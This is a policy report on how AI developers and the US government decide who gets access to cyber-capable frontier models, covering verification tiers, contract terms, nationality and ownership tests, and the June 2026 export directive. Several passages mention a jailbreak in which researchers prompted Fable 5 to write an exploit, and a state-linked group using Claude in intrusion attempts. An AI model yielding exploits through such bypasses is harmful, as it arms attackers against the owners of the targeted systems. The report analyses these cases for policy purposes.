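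OpenAI checks the model of an applicant's security key using signed information that the device sends during registration. It currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120. Turning on the required security settings disables passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery. Thieves can then no longer use these methods to get into the account, but an owner who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose it.

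Accounts managed by an employer also cannot use these settings. The forum user who passed the Persona check had such an account. The work address was not eligible, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one, but the new account then failed. The individual route does not count an employer-managed address as evidence that someone works in security, though it is arguably better evidence than a new personal address.

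An administrator at the applying organisation must approve and submit the request. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, planned work and workspace. Most companies should start with Blue, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks, involves "stronger verification" and more access controls. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not publish a list of accepted proofs, so a testing firm cannot tell beforehand whether CREST accreditation would be enough or would only help. Without a published list, OpenAI can judge unusual applicants more flexibly, but outsiders are less likely to spot inconsistent decisions.

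OpenAI requires organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber to register the internet addresses from which their software will contact the model, according to its setup guidance. This control is easy to enforce, and it stops a thief from using a stolen API key unless the thief can also send requests through the organisation's network.

OpenAI relies more on its contract with organisations. Its participant terms in August, under the program's earlier name, made the customer guarantee that everything on the application form was "true and correct in all respects". The employee who signed attested only that the information was correct to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry. An honest error could therefore have put the company in breach even if the employee's attestation was true. The customer also had to report material changes, so a company that replaced its security team couldn't rely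 on its old answers.

The terms limited use to legitimate, defensive and authorised work by the customer's own staff. They prohibited unauthorised access, credential theft, data theft and help for sanctioned groups. They allowed malware analysis, responsible disclosure and planning for red-team exercises, as long as nobody attacked live systems without permission. The customer was responsible for everything done through its approved accounts and keys, and had to tell OpenAI immediately if it suspected misuse.

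The customer also had to indemnify OpenAI, which meant covering OpenAI's costs if somebody else brought a claim over use that broke the terms. OpenAI's main service agreement limits how much a customer can owe, but the terms removed that limit. If a thief stole a customer's key and used the model to break into a hospital, and the hospital won damages from OpenAI, the customer would probably have to pay the whole amount plus legal fees. Government bodies were exempt where the law prohibited them from making such a promise.

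An uncapped indemnity gives a careful company a strong reason to protect its keys. It does much less to deter a malicious applicant who expects not to get caught, or a shell company with no assets to seize. Organisations with valuable assets and cautious lawyers are the most likely to hesitate to sign, and many of them are the defenders most worth admitting. The clause moves the cost of misuse from OpenAI to the customer, but agreeing to it shouldn't count as evidence that the customer is trustworthy.

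OpenAI could also take any action it considered necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business, including suspending access without a refund, asking for more documents and adding conditions. Anthropic reserves a similar power to narrow or withdraw access, but ties it to activity that violates its policies. Quick suspension is useful when an account may have been stolen, but OpenAI's wording would also have allowed it to suspend customers for business reasons when they had done nothing wrong.

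### What Google publishes

Google vets organisations that apply to Fairwind by verifying their security history and examining their "record of ethical operations", according to Google DeepMind. Members must use phishing-resistant MFA, give each user a separate login and track how employees use the restricted Gemini model. They may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and cannot share or resell the model.

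Google's attention to past conduct is welcome, because a certificate in penetration testing does not show whether its holder once attacked a competitor. But Google does not explain what would count against an applicant. It might see a hospital group that suffered a ransomware attack four years ago as careless, or as an organisation that has learned from the attack and needs the help. A new company has almost no history to examine. Google also publishes no target time for its decisions, promising only to respond to eligible partners as soon as it can.

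An applicant can prepare properly for Anthropic's Red Team review and partly for OpenAI's, but can do little before Google's review except contact Google's account team. Publishing the evidence that a program accepts saves honest applicants a lot of wasted effort. It also shows attackers what to fake, but that danger is small when reviewers check each item with its issuer.

### Three applicants under Anthropic's rules

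A bank with a 40-person in-house red team might have a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, several OSCP-certified testers, and a senior manager who authorises each test in writing. It could apply for Red Team Access through an enterprise or API account if it can also attest to the six required controls. If it counts as a critical infrastructure operator, it would also have to provide its registry listing. If the bank qualifies for Defense Access, the lower tier, Anthropic gives it that access while the Red Team review is under way.

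The same bank, however large, would have a case for Specialized Access only if its team was authorized to test something like the infrastructure for transfers between banks and could name necessary work that Red Team Access blocks. If the bank hires outside testers, the testing firm should apply separately.

Another example is a penetration testing firm that two experienced testers founded eight months ago. Both hold offensive security certifications, and they have a good reference from a client, but the firm has no CVE credit, accreditation or other proof from the main list. It can't use the smaller-firm route for another four months because its registration is too new. For now it could seek Defense Access, which would let it analyse malware and confirm flaws but not carry out the penetration tests that are its main business. It would also need separate approval to use the model for clients.

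A recent CVE credit naming the firm would change its position immediately. A credit in a founder's own name might not count, since Anthropic wants these proofs in the firm's name. The founders could improve their chances by asking for the company to be credited the next time they report a flaw. They would still need to meet the security requirements, including background checks on both founders.

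A freelance penetration tester with an OSCP certification can apply only for Defense Access, and no further personal certificate would open a higher tier. The approval would cover independent research and bug bounty work, but not jobs for clients. If the freelancer registered a company, the rules would treat it as an organisation. After a year, the company would still not qualify through the smaller-firm route, which requires two certified testers. It could avoid that requirement with a CVE credit in its name or a testing accreditation. A one-person company could therefore conceivably meet the Red Team requirements, while a more experienced freelancer working as an individual could not apply for that tier.

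Anthropic may still turn down an applicant that matches its list, because it also considers whether defence is the organisation's main business, how confidently it can confirm what the organisation does, and several risks related to location and customers. Before it introduced the tiers, Anthropic acknowledged in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. The bank should therefore not schedule an important test that depends on getting access within two weeks.

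## Nationality, ownership and location

A security team can pass every check on identity, skill and security controls and still lose access because of its members' nationality, its location or its owners. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

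### Four tests for one engineer

A program can screen users by citizenship and physical location, and organisations by place of registration and ownership. These four criteria can point to different countries, although people often lump them together as "American" or "foreign". For example, an engineer from India might live in Ohio on a temporary work visa and test control systems for a local power company that is registered in Delaware and majority-owned by a Spanish energy group.

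| Test | Answer for this engineer | Result under a "US only" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | India | Refused |
| Location | Ohio | Admitted |
| Registration | Delaware | Admitted |
| Ownership | Mostly Spanish | Refused |

The answers can also change while the engineer keeps doing the same work. A week of remote work from Shanghai would change the location answer, and the ownership answer would change if the Spanish group sold its stake to an American pension fund. US export law treats permanent residents much like citizens, so getting a green card would satisfy its version of the citizenship test.

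Tests of nationality, location, registration and ownership each address a different danger, and a test designed for one does little against the others. Nationality matters because a foreign government might put pressure on one of its citizens, for example through relatives at home. Location determines which police force can seize a laptop. A company's registration determines where a developer can sue, and its ownership determines who can give it orders.

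### The developers' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of countries where people may use their models. China and Russia are on none of the lists, and some poorer countries are missing too. A defender in an unsupported country has no ordinary account to use when applying for an access program.

Developers apply these lists mainly by checking location, which they can estimate from an internet address or a phone number. A virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, gets around the simplest checks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations, although Anthropic did not offer Claude in China. The lists make access harder for honest people in unsupported countries, but they can be a minor obstacle for a government's hackers.

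Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025, which bars organisations controlled by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organisations themselves operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned by such companies, directly or indirectly. Previously, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad may have to obey its parent.

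Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a Dutch security firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company only 36 percent of the Dutch firm. But it controls the holding company, which controls the Dutch firm, so Anthropic's rule would probably exclude the firm. The registration number that applicants submit identifies the Dutch firm but may not identify the Shanghai company.

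Sanctions law adds prohibitions that developers cannot waive. US companies generally may not serve people or organisations that the Treasury has blocked, or companies in which blocked parties together own at least 50 percent. A joint venture owned equally by two companies would therefore fail the Treasury's test if one of them was blocked. If one owner was instead an unsanctioned Chinese company, the venture would not cross Anthropic's ownership threshold, although Anthropic could still decide that the Chinese company controlled it.

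US officials were also concerned that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A link could be a minority shareholder, an equipment supplier or a large customer. Applicants can look up their owners, but they cannot prepare for a test of "links" unless somebody defines the term.

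### From the directive to the reversal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government learned of the researchers' report.

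David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account, in which the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor. Anthropic later tested other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, could produce the same exploit.

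The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans only if it had known which users were American.

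Two days later, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, had equivalent abilities (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). If they were right, the controls deprived defenders of a tool without limiting attackers much.

The letter named only the two new models, so some Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview. They included Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Oddly, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, the model with its strongest safeguards yet, while selected companies kept using one it had considered too dangerous to release.

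On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made an exception for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. An annex to the new letter named more than 100 US companies and agencies that could have Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

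The exception solved the problem of the engineer in Ohio if the power company was on Commerce's list. Access now depended on Commerce approving the organisation, which it could do once for a whole team, rather than on each user's citizenship. A similar company that was not on the list had no access, even if its whole security team was American, because Anthropic was restoring the model only to organisations that Commerce had approved.

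On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of selected partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", a phrase quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do, and it limited the initial release at the government's request. Semafor called the partners "government-approved". Sharing a list gives officials less power than approving one, at least on paper, but after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI would probably have found it hard to keep a partner that officials disliked. The company called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want such reviews to become the long-term default, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

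Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Although foreign users no longer needed an export licence, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government before restoring Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States.

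Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, for Americans as well as foreigners, though it also interrupts ordinary coding more often. An American criminal could have used the original bypass as easily as a foreign criminal. Commerce probably framed its concern in terms of foreign nationals because the law available to it was export law, which governs transfers to foreigners.

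### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such letters take effect immediately, with no public comment period. The department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, but never to control access to an AI model.

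The letter relied on the idea of a deemed export. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national is an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same room in California. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule applies only when somebody "releases" technology or source code. Giving the Indian engineer a secret turbine design would clearly be a release, but it is much less clear that letting the engineer type questions to a model would be.

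Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and any access to it. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Of the three, weights fit export law best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff but hardly any customers. It could even lock out some of the researchers who were needed to fix the bypass.

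The government has a stronger case for controlling outputs. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a working exploit might meet that definition. The model also clearly releases its answer to the user. But Commerce required a licence for the models themselves and, as the Harvard Law Review points out, did not name any outputs or the controlled items they would help to build.

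That leaves the access that a defender program gives its members. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power. The House had passed the bill in January.

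The government could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering a finished program's source code, which is possible but laborious. Even so, export rules do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export. The comparison seems strong, although an easy method of distillation would weaken it.

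The letter's worldwide reach was also a problem. One of the rules it cited covers military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Commerce used that rule to require a licence for foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

Some lawyers were more sympathetic. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a case for acting first and settling the technical facts afterwards, because officials cannot take back a dangerous capability once a foreigner has used it. That is a good argument for an emergency power, but only if the decision is reviewed soon afterwards, and Commerce's letter provided for no such review.

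Legion LegalTech, a small California firm that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. The company was American, but some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Legion therefore passed the registration test even though those developers failed the citizenship test. The company argued that the directive exceeded the department's powers and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

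Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published on July 31 by Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion. The court never decided whether using a model is an export. Commerce could therefore use the same theory again, and the next company would have to challenge it from the beginning, perhaps with only days to prevent the damage.

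Commerce has since shown that it can control remote access without checking anyone's nationality. In November, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on data centres that rent out advanced chips. These data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as a control on how data centres use the chips, so the rule seems to avoid the disputed claim that remote use is itself an export. The rule covers chips and not models, but it depends on a customer's ownership and headquarters, which a cloud company can check.

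### The voluntary process of June 2

President Trump had set up a gentler process ten days before the directive. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to be covered. Under the framework, a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with officials.

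The order does not define a trusted partner or set a nationality test. It bars reading its section on model releases as authority for compulsory licensing, but this gave Anthropic limited protection because the Commerce Department's power came from a different law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned in June that the voluntary process could become compulsory in practice.

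In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. He also confirmed that the June directive had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary export licence also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval, so BIS could stop everyone from using a model without it.

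Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but refused to disclose the contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate commitment with the White House to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball described this as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

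Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a published list of cyber benchmarks would help an attacker choose a model. Secrecy is harder to justify for the criteria used to pick partners. Anthropic and the government jointly review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, much as envisaged in the order. An applicant rejected because of a foreign parent company could seek a different owner or a lower tier, but only if told why it was rejected.

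### How much a passport reveals about a defender

A serious argument for nationality tests is that a company with honest intentions could use a model to find unpatched vulnerabilities and then be legally required to report them to its government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Since 2021, China has also required makers of network products to report flaws in them to a government ministry within two days.

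This argument supports screening applicants by ownership and location much more than by citizenship. The rule on reporting flaws applies to companies that do business in China, regardless of their engineers' citizenship. A Chinese citizen at a German firm in Munich may face pressure from Beijing, but does not control what the firm reports. The table shows how three rules would apply to five hypothetical people.

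| Person | June 12 directive | Location in a supported country | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer on a work visa at the Spanish-owned utility in Ohio | Needs a licence | Passes | Passes |
| The same engineer with US permanent residence | No licence needed | Passes | Passes |
| Canadian developer in Canada, working for an American-owned firm | Needs a licence | Passes | Passes |
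| American engineer in Texas whose US-registered employer is 60 percent owned by a company in China | No licence needed | Passes | Fails |
| Chinese citizen at a German-owned security firm in Munich | Needs a licence | Passes | Passes |

The directive would have stopped the Canadian developer but not the American whose employer takes orders from China. If the worry is that a hostile government could direct how an organisation uses the model, the directive should have stopped the American instead.

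Citizenship is also weak evidence of intent. In December 2025, two American security professionals, one of whom had managed incident response, pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks on US companies. Two months earlier, an Australian who had run a US defence contractor's hacking-tools business admitted selling its exploits to a Russian broker. All three would have passed a test that admitted citizens of the US and its close allies. These cases are too few to show how often people of each nationality misuse their access, but they show that checking citizenship does not replace supervision.

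An example with invented figures illustrates the tradeoff in a citizenship test. Suppose that approved teams employ 700 citizens and 300 foreign nationals, that one citizen in a thousand would misuse the access in a given year, and that foreign nationals are twice as likely to do so. The program should then expect 1.3 cases of misuse a year, 0.7 by citizens and 0.6 by foreign nationals. Excluding all the foreign nationals would prevent 46 percent of the misuse but remove 30 percent of the staff, or 500 people for each case prevented per year.

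Closer monitoring that halved everyone's risk of misusing the model would prevent slightly more cases, 50 percent, without excluding anybody. If foreign nationals were ten times as likely as citizens to misuse the model, excluding them would prevent 81 percent of cases, but nobody has shown a difference like that for foreign nationals in general. Such a difference is more plausible for a narrow group, such as employees of a company controlled by a hostile state, and an ownership test can exclude that group directly.

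Security teams are also often international. The June 26 letter had to exempt the foreign employees of American organisations because otherwise many teams could not have worked normally. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. An employer that applied such controls strictly might have to take a model away from its best malware analyst because of their nationality and give it to a less able colleague.

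The programs' identity checks were not designed to answer the question either. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder has become a US permanent resident. To apply the June 12 test, Anthropic would have needed immigration records as well as a photo ID for every user, and would have had to keep them up to date. That could take months for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Even for Red Team Access, which is limited to 75 users per organisation, it would mean collecting sensitive documents that would attract thieves.

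An operator that must consider nationality could start with the organisation. Sanctions and control by a hostile state are reasonable grounds for refusal, and the operator can check for both before it admits a team. For staff, it could rely on the employer's background checks, user limits and activity logs, which apply to Americans too. The operator should also know its approved users' citizenship in advance, so that if a government imposes a citizenship rule, it can suspend only the people the rule covers.

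## Government agencies and allied states

An ownership test takes only one step for a government agency, because its owner is a state. If the state is friendly, developers tend to count that in the agency's favour. Google, for instance, puts governments first among Fairwind's priorities. Anthropic requires a company's in-house red team to prove that the company runs a security program, for example with an audit certificate, but doesn't require this proof from government red teams.

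AI developers have good reasons to favour government agencies when granting access. A ministry is hard to impersonate for long, and it can't dissolve itself after an incident as a shell company can. Many agencies also have a legal duty to protect other people's systems. A national cyber agency that learns of a flaw in hospital software can warn every hospital in the country, and it may already know from incident reports whether criminals are exploiting the flaw.

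Government status does not guarantee that an agency will keep its access safe. The US National Security Agency would have passed any check of its identity or skill, but in April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a stolen exploit for Microsoft Windows that the agency had developed. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

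The forms can also be a poor fit for agencies. Anthropic tells government teams to verify as a business and have a business registration number ready, but some public bodies may not have one.

### Agencies that both defend and attack

A purely defensive agency wants the flaws it finds to be fixed, but one that also breaks into foreign networks has a reason to keep some flaws secret, because a patch would make them useless to it. Many agencies do both defensive and offensive work. The NSA protects US military and classified networks and spies on foreign ones, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. A rule that admitted only agencies with no offensive role would exclude some of the most capable defenders.

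In October, Anthropic said it takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the model's capabilities. OpenAI instead restricts the type of work. Its August terms for Government Trusted Access for Cyber (GTAC), the public-sector branch of its program, prohibited offensive operations, unauthorised access, phishing, sabotage and improving malware.

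The NSA's use of Mythos shows how hard either rule is to apply. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had described the model breaking into classified systems during testing. GovCon Wire reported that a US official later said this was an authorised red-team test of internal networks, and that the NSA had its access through Project Glasswing. An attack on a foreign ministry could use the same commands. The difference is who owns the target and whether they agreed, and a developer may be unable to check either on a classified network.

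Eligibility could instead depend on what an agency does with the flaws it finds. US agencies already have a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The GTAC terms did not require disclosure. An agency's defensive team could find a flaw in a common router during permitted work and mention it to colleagues who hack foreign networks, who could then exploit it without using the model. Requiring agencies to report every flaw they find in other people's software to its maker within a fixed period would remove much of this risk. Some intelligence agencies would refuse, and their refusal would help the developer decide whether to grant them access.

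### Routes for US public bodies

OpenAI promised on April 30 to extend Trusted Access to governments "at every level". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, the plan covers federal, state and local bodies, and work ranging from national security missions to public health and benefit payments.

The GTAC terms narrowed this, permitting approved users to do authorised defensive work for a government mission, a government's own systems, or "government-validated protected infrastructure". The last category could include a private power company if a government vouched for it, so officials have some influence over which companies benefit.

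OpenAI let contractors, defence companies and security vendors use GTAC only to support approved government work. For example, a contractor that monitors a state benefits agency's network could, with approval, use GTAC to analyse malware found there. It could not use that access to check its own payroll system, or build the model into a scanner for sale to other agencies. The restriction stops vendors from using a government contract to get a commercial advantage. It also leaves a gap, because attackers often reach an agency through a contractor's own systems, and the contractor would need separate approval to search those for flaws.

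Anthropic has no equivalent of GTAC, so agencies apply to the same Cyber Verification Program as companies. A contractor that tests an agency's systems needs separate approval from Anthropic for external use, which means serving a customer. A national cyber agency could need this approval too, because basic approval covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and most of the systems such an agency protects belong to others. If the agency examines a hospital's network free of charge, it is unclear whether the hospital counts as a customer. OpenAI's category of validated infrastructure handles that case better.

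Anthropic's November 30 offer to US public-sector teams runs on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's government cloud. GovCloud is the first AWS region where approved customers can use Mythos for work subject to ITAR, the US rules on military technology. Anthropic promoted the offer by citing Booz Allen, a large government contractor. One Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days. Booz Allen estimated that the review would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

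GovCloud customers reach the models through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's general instructions limit approved access on Bedrock to organisations exempt from data retention, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety alerts. If that limit also applies in GovCloud, Anthropic will find it harder to notice misuse by agencies than by ordinary customers.

The credits that Anthropic set aside for state and local governments pay for its public models, and StateScoop reported that the scheme was separate from Glasswing. A city that receives credits still has to apply for verification before its staff can do the work that the public models block.

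### Which US agencies have had access

The civilian agency with the clearest record of access is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's systems at various stages of development. Access for evaluation doesn't mean that either body could use the models to search government networks for flaws.

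The best-documented defence user is the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Its use of Mythos was awkward for the administration, which had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the June export directive, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), even though the directive was aimed at foreign nationals.

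The institutions allowed to use Mythos 5 again from June 26 included government agencies. Moon does not name the agencies, and it is unconfirmed whether or when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, got access to Mythos. Civilian agencies can now apply under the GovCloud offer, but the offer does not show which ones have been approved.

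### Who counts as an ally

OpenAI's April plan referred to the "US and its allies" without naming the allies. Anthropic's instructions for Specialized Access, its highest tier, don't mention allied governments or list the countries whose agencies qualify.

The joint review for that tier still gives the US government a large say. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad. A foreign agency therefore needs Anthropic's agreement and, in practice, probably the US government's too. Neither Anthropic nor the US government has published what happens if they disagree.

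Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* relays a Financial Times report, based on one unnamed source, that Glasswing's June expansion reached 15 countries outside the United States. This is the closest thing to a list of those countries. Nine of them are in NATO. Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea are "major non-NATO allies" under US law, but so are Egypt and Pakistan, which are not among the 15. The other two, Switzerland and India, fit neither category, since Switzerland is neutral and India has no defence treaty with the United States. If the report is right, Anthropic and the government were not applying a strict alliance rule in June.

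The list covers countries with new partners, but most of those partners may be companies, so it doesn't show that all 15 governments had access. South Korea is one of the few countries where reports identify a public body among the partners. Its science ministry had asked Anthropic for vulnerability information before publication and was seeking access to AI models, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Security Sovereignty Shaken by 'Mythos Shock'*. The ministry then joined Glasswing through the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the country's main cyber incident response body, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*. Herald Business also listed KISA as a participant. Three Korean companies that had recently invested in Anthropic reportedly joined at the same time, so it is hard to separate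 diplomatic reasons for Korea's early inclusion from commercial ones.

### ENISA's five months

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the national authorities of all 27 member states, including four outside NATO. Reports of its access are hard to reconcile. The Financial Times reported in early June that ENISA and NATO had received access. Later that month, Constantin reported that the US directive had cut off ENISA's access. In September, the European Commission confirmed that the agency had access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

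Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) partly explains this by reporting that Anthropic had promised access three months before ENISA got it. The June reports may have described an approval that the agency could not yet use. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the whole negotiation took five months. By the end, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access.

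The table shows what is known about foreign and international bodies. "Confirmed" means that the developer or a public authority has acknowledged the access.

| Date | Body | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Tested Anthropic's systems, before the first Mythos model | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| May 2026 | South Korea's science ministry | Sought access and early vulnerability information | Reported by Asia Business Daily |
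| Early June 2026 | NATO | Received access | Reported by Durán |
| Early June 2026 | ENISA | Received access, or a promise of it | Reported by Durán |
| Early June 2026 | Japan, India, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and nine other countries | Gained Glasswing partners; in most cases no government agency identified | Reported by Durán |
| June 2026 | KISA, for South Korea's science ministry | Joined Glasswing | Reported by Korea JoongAng Daily and Herald Business |
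| By June 19, 2026 | ENISA | Lost access after the US directive | Reported by Constantin |
| September 10, 2026 | ENISA | Had access to Mythos 5 for testing | Confirmed by the European Commission |
| September 11, 2026 | ENISA | Was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Reported by BDM |

ENISA's access was for testing, so it might not allow the agency to scan European power grids or hospitals. It also doesn't cover national authorities such as Germany's BSI, which would need their own approval. The table can't show which of the bodies that joined in June regained access to Mythos 5 after the directive, or when.

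### What European governments have done since June

The European Commission presented an AI cybersecurity plan on July 7, a week after the United States lifted its controls. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan in the context of Europe's reliance on American developers. In Britain, the NCSC launched Cyber Shield, which is meant to use frontier AI in national defence to simulate attacks and defend against them, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*.

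Meanwhile, the EU kept negotiating with the American companies. Testing models from both Anthropic and OpenAI protects ENISA if one of them withdraws or has a long outage, but it offers little protection if the US government holds back both companies' models, as it did in June.

### Whether alliance membership is a good test

One reason to favour allies is that they share intelligence. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand do so through the Five Eyes alliance, which warned in June that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence. If someone stole an approved account and used it against a Canadian bank, Canada's cyber agency could alert its American counterpart within hours. Allies also tend to have extradition treaties and arrangements for sharing evidence, which make it easier to prosecute the thief.

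Allied governments also seem less likely to pass a model's capabilities to a hostile state. Anthropic considers the risk that somebody diverts the capabilities or that a government compels access. But an alliance is only indirect evidence about a particular organisation. US officials worried about a South Korean telecommunications provider's links to China, even though South Korea is a treaty ally. Allied states have laws that compel companies to help their intelligence services, and allies sometimes spy on each other.

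Matthew Ferren, who used to develop military cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, argued for faster allied access in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. He wanted as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some attackers got them too. He cited estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind the American ones. If so, a three-month wait like ENISA's would use up between 38 percent and all of the time defenders have before China catches up. But the estimates cover models in general, and the gap in hacking ability may be different.

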